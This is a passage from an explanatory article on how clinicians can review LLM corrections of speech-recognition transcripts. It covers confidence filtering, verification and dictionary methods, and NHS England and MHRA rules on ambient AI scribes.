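The invented speaker said "morphine ten milligrams daily, half a bottle of wine most nights, pulse 112", and the recogniser wrote "more fine" for "morphine". Suppose the corrector now makes all three of the earlier mistakes at once and returns "intravenous morphine ten milligrams daily, half a bottle most nights, pulse 121". The review would go like this:

| Raw transcript | Corrected transcript | Reason to play it back | Decision |
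|---|---|---|---|
| more fine | intravenous morphine | Drug and route added | Keep "morphine", delete "intravenous" |
| ten milligrams daily | ten milligrams daily | Unchanged dose | Leave as it is |
| of wine | – | Substance-use term removed | Restore "of wine" |
| 112 | 121 | Measurement replaced | Restore "112" |

"More fine" and "intravenous morphine" are both two words long, so the software would probably report two replacements and no insertion. A reviewer who looked only at insertions would miss the added route, so step 2 treats every replacement as a removal and an addition. The four passages are next to each other, so a reviewer can check them all by playing a few seconds of audio once.

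The software will flag "of wine" only if its list of substance-use terms includes "wine". A list of formal terms such as "alcohol dependence" would miss it, so the list also needs words that patients use, such as "pint", "joint" and "vape". Even the longer list would miss an answer like "a few most nights", which names no substance, but the rule about remarks that disappear completely covers that case.

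If the recogniser itself had dropped "of wine", a reviewer playing back the dose and the pulse would probably hear the missing words, but only because they fall between the two. In a stretch of conversation with no drugs or numbers, nothing would lead the reviewer to the gap. A second recogniser might help, because the reviewer could play back any passage where one transcript has words the other lacks. Otherwise, someone has to listen to the whole recording.

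The surgical study doesn't report how many of GPT-5's repairs involved high-risk content, so the amount of work the sorting would save is unknown. If a quarter did, the 16 checks per transcript would fall to four. Step 5 would then add some checks back, especially for surgical reports, which contain many numbers.

### Sending only doubtful passages to the corrector

Reviewers also have less to do if the corrector changes less. Recognisers can give each word a confidence score, so a developer can send only the doubtful sentences for correction. *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems* tested this on audiobook recordings with three sizes of the recogniser Whisper. A sentence went to a GPT model only if it contained a word with a confidence score below 0.7. The table shows the word error rate (WER) on the easier of the paper's two test sets.

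| Whisper model | Raw transcript | After GPT-3.5 | After GPT-4 | Sentences sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 8.13% | 6.55% | 5.65% | 86.6% |
| Medium | 4.27% | 3.42% | 3.54% | 64.3% |
| Large V3 | 2.78% | 2.86% | 3.21% | 53.0% |

Correction still improved the transcripts from the two weaker recognisers, but it made those from the best one slightly worse, even though the filter let nearly half of its sentences bypass the corrector. The filter therefore doesn't make correction worthwhile for a strong recogniser, but it does leave less to review, because the corrector can't introduce errors into sentences it never receives.

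The researchers also tried a narrower limit, giving the model a list of low-confidence words and telling it to correct only those. On a separate set of recordings, this lowered the WER of Whisper Tiny from 8.51% to 7.55% at best, compared with 6.65% when the model could change anything. The improvement was therefore about half as large, but a developer could have software reject any change to a word that wasn't on the list.

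Neither method deals with mistakes that the recogniser made confidently. The study also doesn't count insertions and omissions separately, so it can't show whether the filters prevent added or dropped words.

### Detecting, correcting and verifying

*Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* describes a corrector that must complete three stages before changing a sentence. First, it checks the sentence for errors and leaves it alone if it appears correct. Second, it locates the suspect word, works out its pronunciation, lists similar-sounding candidates and picks one that fits, repeating this until it is confident in the answer or runs out of attempts. Third, it checks that the answer has the right format and that it completed every step. If either check fails, the original sentence stays.

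The paper's example is a sentence about someone who "wanted to bread a new generation of bakers". The model locates "bread", compares "breed", "bled" and "brand" as replacements, and chooses "breed".

Each added stage reduced insertions (added words) in the Chinese test with DeepSeek v2. The insertion rate was 2.10% with error detection alone, 0.68% once the model had to work through the steps, 0.27% with repeated attempts and 0.20% after the final check. The final rate was still above the raw transcripts' 0.12%.

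The study compared raw and corrected transcripts in 17 combinations of test set, language model and recogniser setting, in Chinese and English. Correction increased insertions in all 17 and omissions in 11, but the total error rate fell every time because the model fixed so many substitutions. A corrected transcript can therefore have more added and dropped words than the raw one, even when the framework prevents most invented text.

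DeepSeek flagged errors in 2,043 sentences and settled on a correction for 1,915 of them. Its final check rejected 347 of these corrections and accepted the other 1,568. Of the sentences with accepted corrections, 383 changed from wrong to completely right, and 98 changed from right to wrong. The model checked its own corrections without the audio, so it had no new evidence.

The full method also used more than three times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a plain prompt. Clinics could probably afford the extra tokens, but a person would still need to check for the remaining insertions and omissions.

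### Replacing terms from a dictionary

A fixed dictionary limits changes more strictly. Oh and colleagues compared free correction by a language model with a method that used a dictionary first. They built the 1,070-entry dictionary from 1,000 of their nursing notes by manually picking out English terms that the recogniser had written in Korean letters and matching them with their English spellings.

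Across all 23,652 notes, Claude Sonnet 4 reduced the character error rate from 23.4% to 14.9% on its own, and to 8.2% with the dictionary applied first. GPT-4o gave similar results, 15.8% on its own and 8.8% with the dictionary.

The researchers don't report a result for the dictionary without a language model. Most of the improvement might have come from the dictionary, in which case a clinic could leave out the language model and avoid the errors it introduces. They also built the dictionary from notes they later used in the test, but these were 4% of the total, so this probably had little effect on the scores.

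A dictionary is easier to review than a language model. Staff can check its 1,070 entries once, while each free-form correction by a language model needs its own check. The software also logged every replacement, but there were 43,507 of them, and only about three quarters were exact matches. The rest came from looser rules, such as matching part of a word, which could make unintended replacements. Oh and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

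Using a dictionary first doesn't remove the need to compare the raw and final texts. A dictionary can drop a patient's remark about wine only if it has an entry for that change, but the language model that runs after it can still drop the remark. Oh and colleagues say that clinicians must review every note before it becomes final.

### NHS England's rules on review and audit

Under NHS England's guidance, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, users are responsible and accountable for the accuracy of what goes into the record. They must check the notes every time, within a period that allows a meaningful review, and correct any mistakes before the notes enter the record. O'Kane and colleagues note that professional standards for surgeons also call for accurate, comprehensive and prompt records.

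These rules concern the note or letter that the tool produces, so a clinician could follow them carefully without ever seeing the corrected transcript or a list of the corrector's changes.

The rules on keeping recordings could make the proposed procedure harder to carry out. Once a professional signs off the summary, the organisation may delete the recording and transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. NHS England suggests telling patients that the recording "will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate". A clinic that keeps recordings for audit would need to tell patients something different. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) describes transparency as essential under the guidance, although clinicians don't need explicit consent to use a scribe for a patient's own care.

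Keeping every recording and transcript creates obligations. Patients have a right to copies, and the organisation must make sure nobody relies on known errors in a transcript. But if it deletes everything at sign-off, auditors can't later find out whether an error came from the recogniser, the corrector or the drafting model. A reasonable compromise is to keep the recording and both transcripts for a sample of consultations, for a fixed period, and delete the rest.

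NHS England asks organisations to audit their clinical documentation continually and to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. The audit sample has to be fairly large. Suppose a corrector introduces a clinically significant error in 4% of transcripts, roughly the rate in the surgical study. An audit of 20 transcripts would have a 44% chance of containing no such error. An audit would need 74 transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

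### Regulation of AI scribes

In July 2026, the UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, published new rules for these tools in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). The rules supersede NHS England's earlier advice that summarising tools would probably count as medical devices. NHS England told hospital trusts about the change the same day in *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026).

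According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, a product isn't a medical device if its only purpose is to transcribe or summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. A corrector used only to produce a transcript presumably isn't one either. That makes the clinician's review more important, because nobody has to test the product to medical device standards before clinicians use it.

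The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that the new rules depend too much on the manufacturer's stated purpose. Similar products could face different rules because their makers market them differently. The debate continues. According to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026), England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, has opened an investigation.

### Does review put too much on clinicians?

Critics say relying on review makes clinicians answer for software they didn't choose and can't properly assess. BMJ Group reports that the MHRA's decision dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who argued that doctors aren't trained to judge the accuracy of these products. O'Kane and colleagues warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks", people who take the blame when an AI system fails.

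Checking the record may also use up the time the tool was supposed to save. In simulations cited in the same review, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. The surgical study cites general practice research where AI scribes cut documentation time by only 42.7 seconds. If that saving is per consultation, four extra ten-second playbacks would use nearly all of it.

NHS England says liability for a negligence claim may default to the trust or primary care provider if no other party is clearly liable, although there is little case law. This may protect a doctor from paying damages, but the doctor remains professionally responsible for the record.

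Critical reading alone often can't expose a plausible mistake, such as the aspirin dose in the surgical study that changed from 300 mg to 75 mg. A reader would need the recording, the prescription or a good memory to notice it. In Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026), Tim Cooper argues that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically. Cooper is a GP and a clinical director at Heidi, which sells an AI scribe and benefits if the responsibility lies with users. Training could still help by teaching clinicians to check every dose.

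Review can work well when someone other than the clinician does part of it. In Zhou and colleagues' study of dictated notes, 63.6% of the raw notes had at least one clinically significant error, compared with 7.8% of the signed ones. The physicians had transcriptionists to check the recordings for them. A clinic could have trained staff listen to the recordings and send the clinician only the passages they couldn't settle. This would cost money, but it would take less of the clinician's time than checking every change.

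O'Kane and colleagues suggest using software to compare dictated details with the patient's existing record and flag any conflict. For example, the clinician would get a warning if the transcript lists intravenous morphine but the prescription is for tablets. The existing record may be wrong or out of date, so the software should not change the text.

Patients can help catch some errors. In another Healthwatch case that Stanciuc describes, a scribe recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, though the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. Most patients know whether they take Prozac or drink wine every night. They are much less likely to notice a wrong laboratory value, and some never read their records, so patients' checks can only supplement the clinic's own.

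A clinic can measure whether the tool is worth using. O'Kane and colleagues recommend recording how long clinicians spend reviewing and editing each note, and logging the errors they miss. If checking notes safely takes more time than the tool saves, the clinic could switch to a more accurate speech recogniser, restrict the corrector or stop using it.
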